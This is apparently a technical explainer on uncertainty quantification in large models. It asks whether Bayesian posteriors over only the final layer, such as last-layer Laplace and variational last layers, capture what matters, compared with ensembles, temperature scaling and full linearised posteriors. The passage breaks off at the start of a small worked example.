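# Whether last-layer Bayesian approximations capture the uncertainty that matters in large models

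## What kinds of uncertainty a large model can have, and which ones matter

A last-layer Bayesian approximation estimates how uncertain a neural network's outputs are by putting a probability distribution over the weights of the final linear layer and keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. That layer is usually a small fraction of a large model, so the method takes much less compute than alternatives such as training the whole network several times. It is unclear whether uncertainty about this one layer tracks the ways a large model goes wrong. The answer depends partly on how the methods work and partly on what people want an uncertainty estimate for, which researchers agree on less than their terminology suggests.

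### From features to probabilities

A classifier turns an input x into a probability for each possible answer in two stages. All the layers before the last, the *backbone*, compute a vector of activations φ(x), the *features*. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W (and usually adds a constant), which gives one number per answer. These numbers are the *logits*, z = Wφ(x). They can take any real value, and the *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

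p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a large language model also fits this description, with the text so far as the input and the tokens of the vocabulary as the K answers. Its last layer is therefore large. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, W has about 410 million entries. Developers who want the model to classify or score a text instead of continuing it often replace this layer with a small *head*. A classification head has one row of weights per category. A reward head has a single row, which is 4,096 weights in this example, and outputs one number that scores a response.

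"The last layer of a language model" can mean a small head, whose uncertainty is about one output for a whole text, or the vocabulary map, which is 100,000 times the size and gives a distribution at every token. Many wordings carry the same meaning, so a token's probability mixes the choice of phrasing with uncertainty about the substance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats this problem as basic to language models.

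### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains however much data one collects. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is unreliable. In language, an ambiguous phrase with several valid readings produces aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mostly on English and then applied to a language with few written resources.

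A single set of probabilities cannot express the forecaster's second predicament. The Bayesian remedy is to consider many settings of the network's weights at once. It begins with a *prior* p(w), a distribution over the weights before any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the *posterior* p(w | D), which favours the settings that fit the data well. A prediction is then an average over settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

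p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks, so every practical method approximates it, often with a few sampled settings of the weights.

Suppose two sampled settings of the weights are used to answer two yes/no questions. On the first question, both settings give "yes" a probability of 50%. On the second, one gives 95% and the other 5%. The average is 50% for both questions, but the first looks like a coin toss, while on the second the predictions conflict and more data might resolve the conflict. A standard formula separates these two kinds of uncertainty using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights (the epistemic part). The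 total is 1 bit for each question, all of it aleatoric for the first but split into 0.29 bits aleatoric and 0.71 bits epistemic for the second.

The arithmetic is correct, but its interpretation can be disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have too many meanings. Researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of densities, information and variances, and these quantities need not agree. With finite data, the mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and it can be far off even in toy problems where exact Bayesian calculation is possible. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the mutual information has no tractable estimator for models as large as language models, and uses an approximate variance instead.

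Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. Suppose two kinds of question have identical features but different right answers. Every setting of the final weights gives both kinds the same prediction, so a last-layer posterior can only treat the mixture of answers as noise. If the backbone can vary too, some settings could give the two kinds different features, and part of the same spread becomes epistemic. A low epistemic score from a last-layer method therefore means that more data would hardly change the final layer, but there may still be much to learn by changing the backbone.

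### Which weights vary

A *last-layer posterior* treats only the weights in the last layer as uncertain, while a *full-network posterior* treats all the weights as uncertain.

A *deep ensemble* estimates uncertainty without an explicit posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several copies of a network, five by default, and averaging their probabilities. Each copy sees the full training set, and the copies differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. These differences were enough to make the copies disagree in useful ways, and giving each copy its own random resample of the data made the results worse. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. They favour the explanation that separate training runs settle on different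 solutions, whereas most Bayesian approximations explore the neighbourhood of one. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation, which may rule the method out for a model whose single training run is already expensive.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, is a fine-tuning method that freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, has about 65,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, and adding BA to W₀ after training lets the model run at its original speed. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288, and in one configuration the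 storage needed for each task fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small matrices are a natural place for a posterior. An *adapter-level posterior* is a distribution over A and B with the pretrained weights held fixed. Since LoRA can change layers deep inside the network, this posterior includes some uncertainty about the features, but only in the directions that the thin matrices allow.

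### Four jobs for an uncertainty score

Which uncertainty matters depends on the decision it will inform. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives the variance when the action is to predict a number under squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state probabilities under logarithmic loss. People facing different decisions may therefore need different measures. For large models, most uses of an uncertainty score fall into four kinds.

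The first is to state the right probability on average. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures this by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. It is stricter than ECE because its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for each input. Lower is better for both.

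A monitor that sends the most doubtful 5% of transcripts to a human reviewer must rank likely errors above likely successes. Its percentages can all be wrong as long as the errors come near the top of the list. The *AUROC* on errors measures this ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5.

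Three imaginary classifiers show that a model's calibration can differ from its ability to separate likely correct answers from likely errors. Each answers the same 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives 98% confidence on half of the questions, where it gets 49 of 50 right, and 62% on the other half, where it gets 31 of 50 right. The third gives the same answers as the second, but with 99.9% confidence on the first half and 99% on the other.

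| Confidence | ECE | NLL | AUROC on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 98% on one half, 62% on the other | 0 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 99.9% on one half, 99% on the other | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The first classifier is perfectly calibrated by ECE but useless for deciding which answers to check. The third is severely overconfident, yet it is exactly as useful as the second for that purpose. NLL separates the first two because it depends on how informative the probabilities are as well as how calibrated they are, but it ranks the third classifier last even though the third is better than the first at finding errors.

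The third job is noticing unfamiliar inputs, those absent or rare in training. This is also measured by an AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A method can do the second job well and this one badly, because uncertainty about the answer differs from unfamiliarity with the question. A model may be familiar with questions about fair coins and still be maximally uncertain of the outcome, or it may give a confident, baseless answer to a question in an unknown format. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that an ordinary single network was highly competitive at deciding which predictions to withhold, but clearly worse than deep ensembles and some other methods at recognising images from outside the collection. This AUROC needs more care than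 the other measures because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the experimenter chose.

Finally, an uncertainty score can show where more data would change the answer. This use is closest to the original idea of epistemic uncertainty, and it matters when someone must choose which examples to label or which action to try. Its measures are *label efficiency*, the accuracy a model reaches for a given number of labels, and *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start.

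The choice of score matters as well as the choice of posterior. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) computed several scores from the same approximate posteriors. With a deep ensemble trained on one set of small images and tested on another, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.860 on the unfamiliar images, while a score that registers only disagreement about the most likely label reached 0.762. In their labelling experiments, which used a different approximate posterior, disagreement about the most likely label was instead the most efficient guide. For deciding which predictions to withhold, they prove that the best order is by expected loss, which corresponds to total uncertainty. This makes sense, because a reviewer should see a likely error whether it comes from noise or from ignorance. The labelling result may be less secure, because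 it compares epistemic scores only with one another. When the 2026 benchmark compared such scores with simpler rules on two tabular datasets, no method beat labelling the examples where an ordinary network's top two probabilities were closest.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is a simple alternative to any posterior for improving calibration. It divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Fitting T means minimising the NLL on held-out validation data, which is an easy one-dimensional problem. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, for example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 51% instead of 67%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular by showing, for example, that it cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Newer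 networks often need less correction, but language models are a partial exception. They are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, according to Mattei and Loureiro, but fine-tuning by reinforcement learning then makes their calibration worse.

Dividing by T never changes which answer has the largest logit, so accuracy stays the same. In a two-class problem it also leaves the order of the inputs untouched. Let Δ be the difference between the two logits. The probability of the favoured answer is

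1 / (1 + exp(−|Δ| / T))

and for every positive T this grows as |Δ| grows. The inputs with the smallest gap between logits are the least certain before scaling and remain so afterwards. In the table, a temperature of about 9.4 would bring the third classifier's 99% down to the correct 62%, but it would also drag the 99.9% down to 68%, where 98% is right. The AUROC stays at 0.78 throughout. The argument covers a reward head too, if the probability that one response is better than another depends on the difference between their two scores in this way.

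With three or more classes, the guarantee no longer holds, and changing the temperature T can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. At T = 1, logits of (3, 2, −10) give a top probability of 73% and logits of (2, 0, 0) give 79%. At T = 4, they give 55% and 45%. The reversal comes from the shape of the softmax and gives no new information about either input.

For a two-class head, comparison with temperature scaling is a fair test of a last-layer posterior. An improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) alone is weak evidence for the posterior, because fitting a single temperature may achieve the same. To rank errors better, detect unfamiliar inputs or find examples worth labelling, a method must change how inputs are ranked by uncertainty. This requires a quantity that varies across inputs differently from the logit gap. The temperature also depends on the quality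 of the validation data used to fit it, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong on new kinds of input.

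## How a last-layer posterior is computed and what it reports

The last-layer posterior has an exact formula for regression with Gaussian noise. Classifiers need an approximation, but the reported uncertainty has the same basic form, so the regression case already shows most of what a last-layer method can and cannot capture.

### Linear regression on fixed features

Hold the backbone fixed, and let the final layer output one number. Write r for the number of features and N for the number of training examples. The model is

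y = wᵀφ(x) + ε

where w contains r weights and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², and s is the *prior scale*. Stack the training features into a matrix Φ with one row per example. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior is then

‖y − Φw‖² / 2σ² + ‖w‖² / 2s²

This expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Its covariance is the inverse of the second derivative:

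S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. At a new input with features φ, the variance of the prediction is the sum of an epistemic part, φᵀSφ, which comes from uncertainty about the weights, and an aleatoric part, σ², which comes from the noise.

Suppose there are two features, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and all 100 training examples have the features (1, 0). Then ΦᵀΦ has 100 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so S is diagonal with entries 1/101 and 1.

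| Features of the new input | Variance φᵀSφ |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.0199 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |

Any input with features (1, 0) gets a variance of 1/101, however strange the input is. If the backbone maps a page of random characters to (1, 0), the page gets the same variance as the training examples. This is an extreme case of *feature collapse*, which a later section covers. The variance also grows with the square of the features' length, so (10, 0) gets almost as high a variance as (0, 1), even though it points in the same direction as the training examples.

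The labels y do not appear in S, so with σ, s and the features held fixed, replacing all 100 labels with random numbers would change the prediction but not its reported epistemic uncertainty.

The prior scale matters most where there are no data. Raising s² from 1 to 4 quadruples the variance at (0, 1) but moves the variance at (1, 0) only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. This is a practical concern for large models because they can have more features than training examples. With 4,096 features and 1,000 examples, at least 3,096 independent directions in feature space have no data, and the variance in each is the prior variance the modeler chose.

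### Neural-linear models

In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) applied this formula to the features of a trained network, a combination now called a *neural-linear model*. They wanted to find good settings for expensive experiments, such as training other networks, by using predictions and their uncertainty to choose what to try next. The usual tool for this was a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations.

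Snoek and colleagues first train a network with an ordinary linear output. They then discard that output layer, compute the features of all N observations and fit a Bayesian linear regression to them. The time this takes grows only linearly with N, and the backbone does not change in the Bayesian step. They also tried training the backbone to maximise the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over all settings of w. This gave similar results but required inverting an r-by-r matrix at every update, so they kept the first procedure, which takes less computation.

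They sampled many values of the prior and noise variances, favouring those that made the observations more probable, and averaged over them.

The choice of features caused more trouble. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These outputs have no upper limit, so they could produce extremely large variances, which made the search explore too much. Snoek and colleagues switched to tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. With r such features, φᵀSφ cannot exceed r times the prior variance.

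### Last-layer Laplace for classification

A classifier has no exact formula, because the softmax makes the posterior non-Gaussian. A *Laplace approximation* uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the inverse curvature of the loss as its covariance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give the procedure for the last layer. With two classes, it has five steps:

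1. Train the network as usual and keep its final weights w*.
2. Pass the training set through the network once and add up the curvature of the loss, H = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φₙφₙᵀ, where pₙ is the predicted probability for example n.
3. Add the prior and invert: S = (H + I/s²)⁻¹.
4. For a new input, treat the logit as Gaussian with mean w*ᵀφ and variance v = φᵀSφ.
5. Convert this distribution into a probability, either by sampling logits and averaging the resulting probabilities or with the *probit formula*,

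p ≈ sigmoid( w*ᵀφ / √(1 + πv/8) )

where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)).

The square root acts as a temperature that depends on the input. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, the probit formula can therefore change how a two-class model ranks inputs by confidence, as long as v differs enough between them. If v is nearly constant, the posterior has almost the same effect as a single temperature. In either case the logit keeps its sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

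If the same 100 examples at (1, 0) are all labelled "yes" and the prior variance is 1, training gives the weights (3.36, 0) and a 96.6% probability of "yes". Each example adds only 0.032 to the curvature, compared with 1 in the regression, so the variance at (1, 0) is 0.24, far more than the regression's 1/101. Confident predictions add little curvature because a wide range of weights would fit the same labels almost equally well.

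The ordinary network ignores the second feature, so it gives 96.6% at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 10). The probit formula gives 96.1%, 94.0% and 63% at the same points. The method works as intended here because the unfamiliar part of the input appears in the features.

With r features and K classes, the exact covariance has rK rows and columns, or about 4 trillion entries for 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also use a *Kronecker* approximation, which replaces the large matrix with an r-by-r matrix and a K-by-K matrix, about 5 million entries in total. Under this approximation, a new input can change only the overall size of the logits' covariance, not its pattern across the classes.

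The conversion from logits to probabilities also limits what the method can report. The probit formula returns one probability. Gillis and Trappenberg note that closed-form methods offer only their built-in measure of uncertainty unless the user samples from them, so getting the mutual information between the answer and the weights requires sampling logits.

In principle, the *weight decay* used in training determines the prior scale, because this penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but people often tune the scale afterwards. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, under the probit formula, raising the prior variance never increases confidence on any input, so a large value reduces confidence on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. They reject tuning on ordinary validation data alone because those data lie close to the training set. Their criterion also favours low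 confidence on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs, for which they used images of random noise.

The method needs no retraining, so it is convenient for existing networks. Developers still build tools for it, such as *laplax* (2025), a package for networks written in the JAX framework.

### Variational last layers

A *variational* method chooses a family of simple distributions and trains their parameters until one of them is close to the posterior. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, do this for the last layer with a method they call VBLL. They describe the weights by a Gaussian q with mean m and covariance S, and they usually train m and S together with the backbone. For regression, the objective is

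Σₙ [ log p(yₙ | mᵀφₙ, σ²) − φₙᵀSφₙ / 2σ² ] − KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises variance at the training examples. The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far q is from the prior. It grows without limit as S shrinks towards zero, so training cannot remove all uncertainty. The expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

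If the features are fixed, setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

S⁻¹ = ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/s²

This is the exact covariance from the start of the section, and at this optimum the bound is tight. So in regression, the variational method differs from a neural-linear model mainly in how the backbone is trained. Joint training favors a backbone that maps training examples to features where the variance is low. The objective contains no term for inputs outside the training set, so it does not directly train the backbone to keep their features distinct.

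Classification needs one more approximation. The expected log probability of the right answer contains the average of log Σₖ exp(zₖ) over the uncertain logits z, which has no simple formula. Moving the average inside the logarithm can only make this term larger, and for a Gaussian logit with mean a and variance v, the average of exp(z) is exactly exp(a + v/2). For an example with right answer c, and leaving out an optional noise term, the bound becomes

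m_cᵀφ − log Σₖ exp( mₖᵀφ + φᵀSₖφ / 2 )

Training therefore needs no sampling, although prediction still requires sampling the logits, which takes little compute. Harrison and colleagues note that this bound is not tight, so the fitted covariance can differ from the posterior's even after perfect optimisation. They also ignore correlations between the weights of different classes.

They fix the prior at mean zero and variance 1, which they found reasonable for outputs normalised to a standard scale. They also offer a version that freezes a trained backbone and fits only the last layer. Comparing the two versions helps show how much of the benefit comes from changing the features. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The AUROC measures how well a model recognises photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar.

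| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.965 | 0.210 | 0.834 |
| VBLL, backbone frozen | 0.024 | 0.943 | 0.063 | 0.843 |
| VBLL, trained with the backbone | 0.022 | 0.969 | 0.040 | 0.849 |

On CIFAR-10, VBLL with a frozen backbone was no better than the ordinary network at recognising house numbers. It improved only when the backbone was trained too. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came without changing the backbone. Laplace had the lowest calibration error of the four on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, where its error was about twice that of the ordinary network. These results are averages over three runs. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration required a posterior.

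Harrison and colleagues also tried the method on features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. They trained heads to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the 12,288 features at each review's last token, using between 10 and 25,000 labelled examples. With few labels, the variational heads had much lower NLL and ECE than a small ordinary network trained on the same features. A last-layer posterior suits this setting because 10 examples leave nearly every direction in a 12,288-dimensional space without data.

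A Gaussian last layer also restricts the shape of the uncertainty. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026) argues that VBLL cannot represent skewed or heavy-tailed uncertainty in the network's output. It shows that Gaussian approximations can understate the tails where training data are scarce, although only in small networks with an uncertain hidden layer. For a reward head, a Gaussian posterior assigns equal probability to an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size, even if the real errors are skewed.

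### Time and memory

The table compares the methods for r features, N training examples and K classes. The Laplace row is for two classes, and the VBLL rows are for classification with a full covariance matrix for each class.

| Method | Backbone | Prior scale | Time to fit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear | Unchanged | Averaged over sampled values | Nr² + r³ | r² |
| Last-layer Laplace | Unchanged | Usually tuned after training | Nr² + r³ | r² |
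| VBLL, backbone frozen | Unchanged | Fixed in advance | NKr² per pass over the data | Kr² |
| VBLL, trained with the backbone | Changed | Fixed in advance | NKr² per pass over the data | Kr² |

For a head with 4,096 features and 100,000 training examples, Nr² is about 1.7 trillion multiplications. A language model with 7 billion weights does about 3.5 trillion to process a single text of 500 tokens, so nearly all the compute used to fit the posterior goes to running the backbone on the training set. The covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

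In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding operation count for a linearised posterior over all p weights of a network as N³ + N²p. With the same number of examples and 7 billion weights, this is about 70 quintillion operations. They also argue that last-layer methods understate epistemic uncertainty because these methods leave out the earlier layers.

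Measured times are similarly favourable. On CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues needed 23 seconds to fit a last-layer Laplace approximation. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and at least 100 for Laplace approximations over all layers. Harrison and colleagues found that VBLL made each training step 5.2% longer.

These low compute and memory requirements apply to small heads. A language model's vocabulary map, with 4,096 features and 100,000 possible tokens, needs far more. A full covariance matrix for each token would have 1.7 trillion entries in total. Even the Kronecker approximation needs a 100,000-by-100,000 matrix, which takes 40 gigabytes. Keeping only a variance for each weight reduces this to 410 million numbers, but it discards all correlations between weights.

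### Overconfidence far from the training data

The best-known theoretical argument for last-layer posteriors concerns ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number δ, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits generally grow in proportion to δ. Hein and colleagues used this fact in 2019 to prove that, under a mild condition on the linear functions, the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier approaches 100% as δ grows for almost every x. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays this but doesn't prevent it.

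Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights changes the limit. Their theorem assumes two classes, a fixed ReLU backbone and a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, and it measures confidence with the probit formula. For every input x, the confidence at δx as δ goes to infinity is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min / 8) )

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. The proof is short. Far from the data, the mean of the logit grows in proportion to δ, but so does its standard deviation. The ratio between them settles at a finite value, which the lengths of the vectors and the smallest eigenvalue then bound. If the backbone also has no bias terms (constants added inside its layers), the confidence stays at or below its limit once δ is large enough.

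The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit may still be very high. In the running example, μ has length 3.36 and λ_min is 0.24, so the limit is 99.998%. With a fixed prior, more data usually shrink λ_min and raise the limit. The guarantee also does not require the Gaussian to be a posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues tried one centred on zero with the same variance for every weight, and the model's confidence far from the data still levelled off below 100%, although its predictions near the data were poor. The guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a particular posterior is good.

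Their experiments fit this reading. On four two-class image tasks, they multiplied images of random noise by 100 and tested whether confidence could separate them from ordinary test images. Last-layer Laplace reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00, while temperature scaling never exceeded about 0.5. The test favoured last-layer Laplace because they had also used noise images to tune its prior scale. The method also lowered confidence on ordinary images. On the handwritten-digit task, average confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The probit formula leaves accuracy unchanged, so at least one of those averages must be far from the true accuracy.

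The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. With noise multiplied by 2,000, average confidence fell to 17% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 99.9% for one trained to classify the ten handwritten digits. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may have been too small for the digit network. The gains were much smaller on real, unscaled images of unfamiliar kinds. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

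A strange text prompt is closer to the house numbers than to the scaled noise, because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be multiplied by 2,000. Language models are also usually transformers, which are not ReLU networks in the theorem's sense because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Most current language models rescale the features to a roughly constant length just before the last layer. This bounds both the logits and φᵀSφ, which then varies almost entirely with the direction of the features. A bizarre prompt gets a high variance only if its features point in a direction that the training examples rarely covered, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

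"Laplace Redux" (2021), which introduced a software toolkit for Laplace approximations, was an early test of the last-layer version on real text. It used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, to detect toxic comments and predict the ratings of product reviews. The test data included demographic groups or reviewers that differed from those in training, while the prior scale was tuned on validation data similar to the training data. Across these and several image tasks, the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and competitive with deep ensembles, but it was also only competitive with temperature scaling.

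## What uncertainty about the earlier layers adds

A last-layer posterior measures uncertainty about how a network should use its features. For instance, a reward model may have too few training examples of legal advice to determine how much weight its last layer should give to a feature that tracks confident wording. The features may also miss something, such as whether a cited case exists, because that distinction made no difference in the training data. Measuring uncertainty about the features requires letting the earlier weights vary. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features. Whether or not that holds in practice, a linear approximation of the network shows exactly how the contributions from the last layer and the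 earlier layers combine.

### Splitting the gradient

A network's output is linear in its last-layer weights w but not in its backbone weights v, so the regression formula does not apply to the whole network directly. The usual remedy is a first-order approximation around the trained weights w* and v*:

f(x) ≈ f*(x) + φ(x)ᵀ(w − w*) + ψ(x)ᵀ(v − v*)

Here f* is the trained network. The vector φ(x) contains the features, because the derivative of wᵀφ with respect to w is φ. The vector ψ(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the backbone weights. By the chain rule, the entry for weight vᵢ is

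ψᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ* ∂φⱼ/∂vᵢ

This is the change in the features as vᵢ varies, with each feature scaled by its weight in the head. A feature with zero weight in the head adds nothing to ψ, however uncertain it is.

The approximation is linear in every weight, so the regression formula now works with a longer feature vector, γ(x) = (φ(x), ψ(x)). If Γ stacks these vectors for the training examples, the full linearised variance is

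γᵀ(ΓᵀΓ/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹γ

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive the same expression from a Laplace approximation over all the weights. Linearising the network improves the predictions, although it might seem to add error. When they sampled weights from the same Gaussian and ran the original network, the fit to a simple curve was so poor that the error bars filled the plot. A small example in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) shows why. The Gaussian extends to weights that the true posterior rules out, where the original network behaves very differently. The linearised predictions stay close to those of the true posterior.

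The same split applies to the *kernel*, which measures how similar two inputs are by the dot product of their feature vectors:

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) + ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′)

The left side is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), and the first term on the right is the last-layer kernel. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) splits the NTK into the last-layer kernel and a remainder from the earlier layers. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) divides it further, into one term for each weight matrix and each bias vector. The NTK multiplied by the prior variance s² is the covariance of the outputs before any data. Leaving out the remainder therefore amounts to assuming from the start that the backbone is exactly right.

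### Why the full variance is never smaller

Suppose the last-layer and full posteriors use the same trained network, prior variance and noise variance. Write the uncertain part of the output as f = g + h, where g comes from the last layer and h from the earlier layers:

g(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(w − w*) and h(x) = ψ(x)ᵀ(v − v*)

Before training, g and h are independent. The labels y carry information only about their sum. By the law of total variance, the uncertainty at any input is

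Var(f | y) = E[ Var(f | y, h) ] + Var( E[f | y, h] )

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the values of h that remain plausible given y.

Now suppose that h were known. Subtracting it from the labels would leave an ordinary last-layer regression with different labels. The last-layer variance does not depend on the labels, so Var(f | y, h) equals φᵀSφ whatever h is. This gives

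full variance = last-layer variance + Var( E[f | y, h] )

The last term is a variance, so it cannot be negative, which proves the inequality at every input. It measures how much the predictions at x would differ if we refit the last layer on top of each backbone that is plausible given the data.

The result also holds for classifiers with a Laplace approximation. The curvature pₙ(1 − pₙ) of each training example replaces 1/σ², so each logit has at least as much variance under the full posterior as under the last-layer posterior.

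Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove a related result for any subset of the weights. In an idealised setting with many examples, they show that adding weights to the subset never lowers the average variance over inputs like the training data. Their proof also shows that this average is σ²/N times the effective number of directions in weight space that the data determine, where σ² is the noise variance and N is the number of training examples. For a last layer with r features, this effective number is at most r. With 4,096 features and 100,000 examples, the last-layer variance on inputs like the training data therefore averages at most about 4% of the noise variance.

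Bobby He and colleagues study infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, whose features hardly move from their random starting values. They prove that a deep ensemble's variance in this setting is at least that of the last-layer posterior and at most that of the full posterior. An ordinary ensemble's variance can be lower than the full posterior's, even though every layer is trained, because its members' initial outputs lack the variance that the earlier layers contribute to the kernel.

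The inequality requires posteriors that keep the correlations between weights. Many methods that need less compute use a *mean-field* approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others. With this approximation, covering more weights can make the posterior worse. Foong and colleagues fitted three small ReLU networks to two separated clusters of points on a line. Mean-field posteriors over all the weights and over the last layer alone both showed no extra uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Bayesian linear regression on the last layer, which keeps the correlations, did show it. They also prove that, with one hidden ReLU layer and fixed input weights, a mean-field last layer can never be more uncertain between two regions than in the more uncertain of the two.

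### Overall size and ranking

The inequality is less of an advantage than it may seem, because the overall size of the variance can be adjusted. If s² and σ² are both multiplied by c, the matrix inside the inverse is divided by c, so every epistemic variance is multiplied by c and the mean prediction stays the same. Multiplying the epistemic variance by a constant fitted on validation data has the same effect without changing the noise estimate.

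Developers have to set the prior scale anyway, and *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) notes that there is no way to choose it in advance. If the last-layer posterior gives every input half the variance of the full posterior, doubling the last-layer variance removes the difference. Like temperature scaling with two classes, this rescaling may improve negative log-likelihood and calibration error, but it cannot change the AUROC of the variance.

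A small network shows a difference that no constant factor can remove. It has two inputs, one feature and three weights:

f(x) = w(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂)

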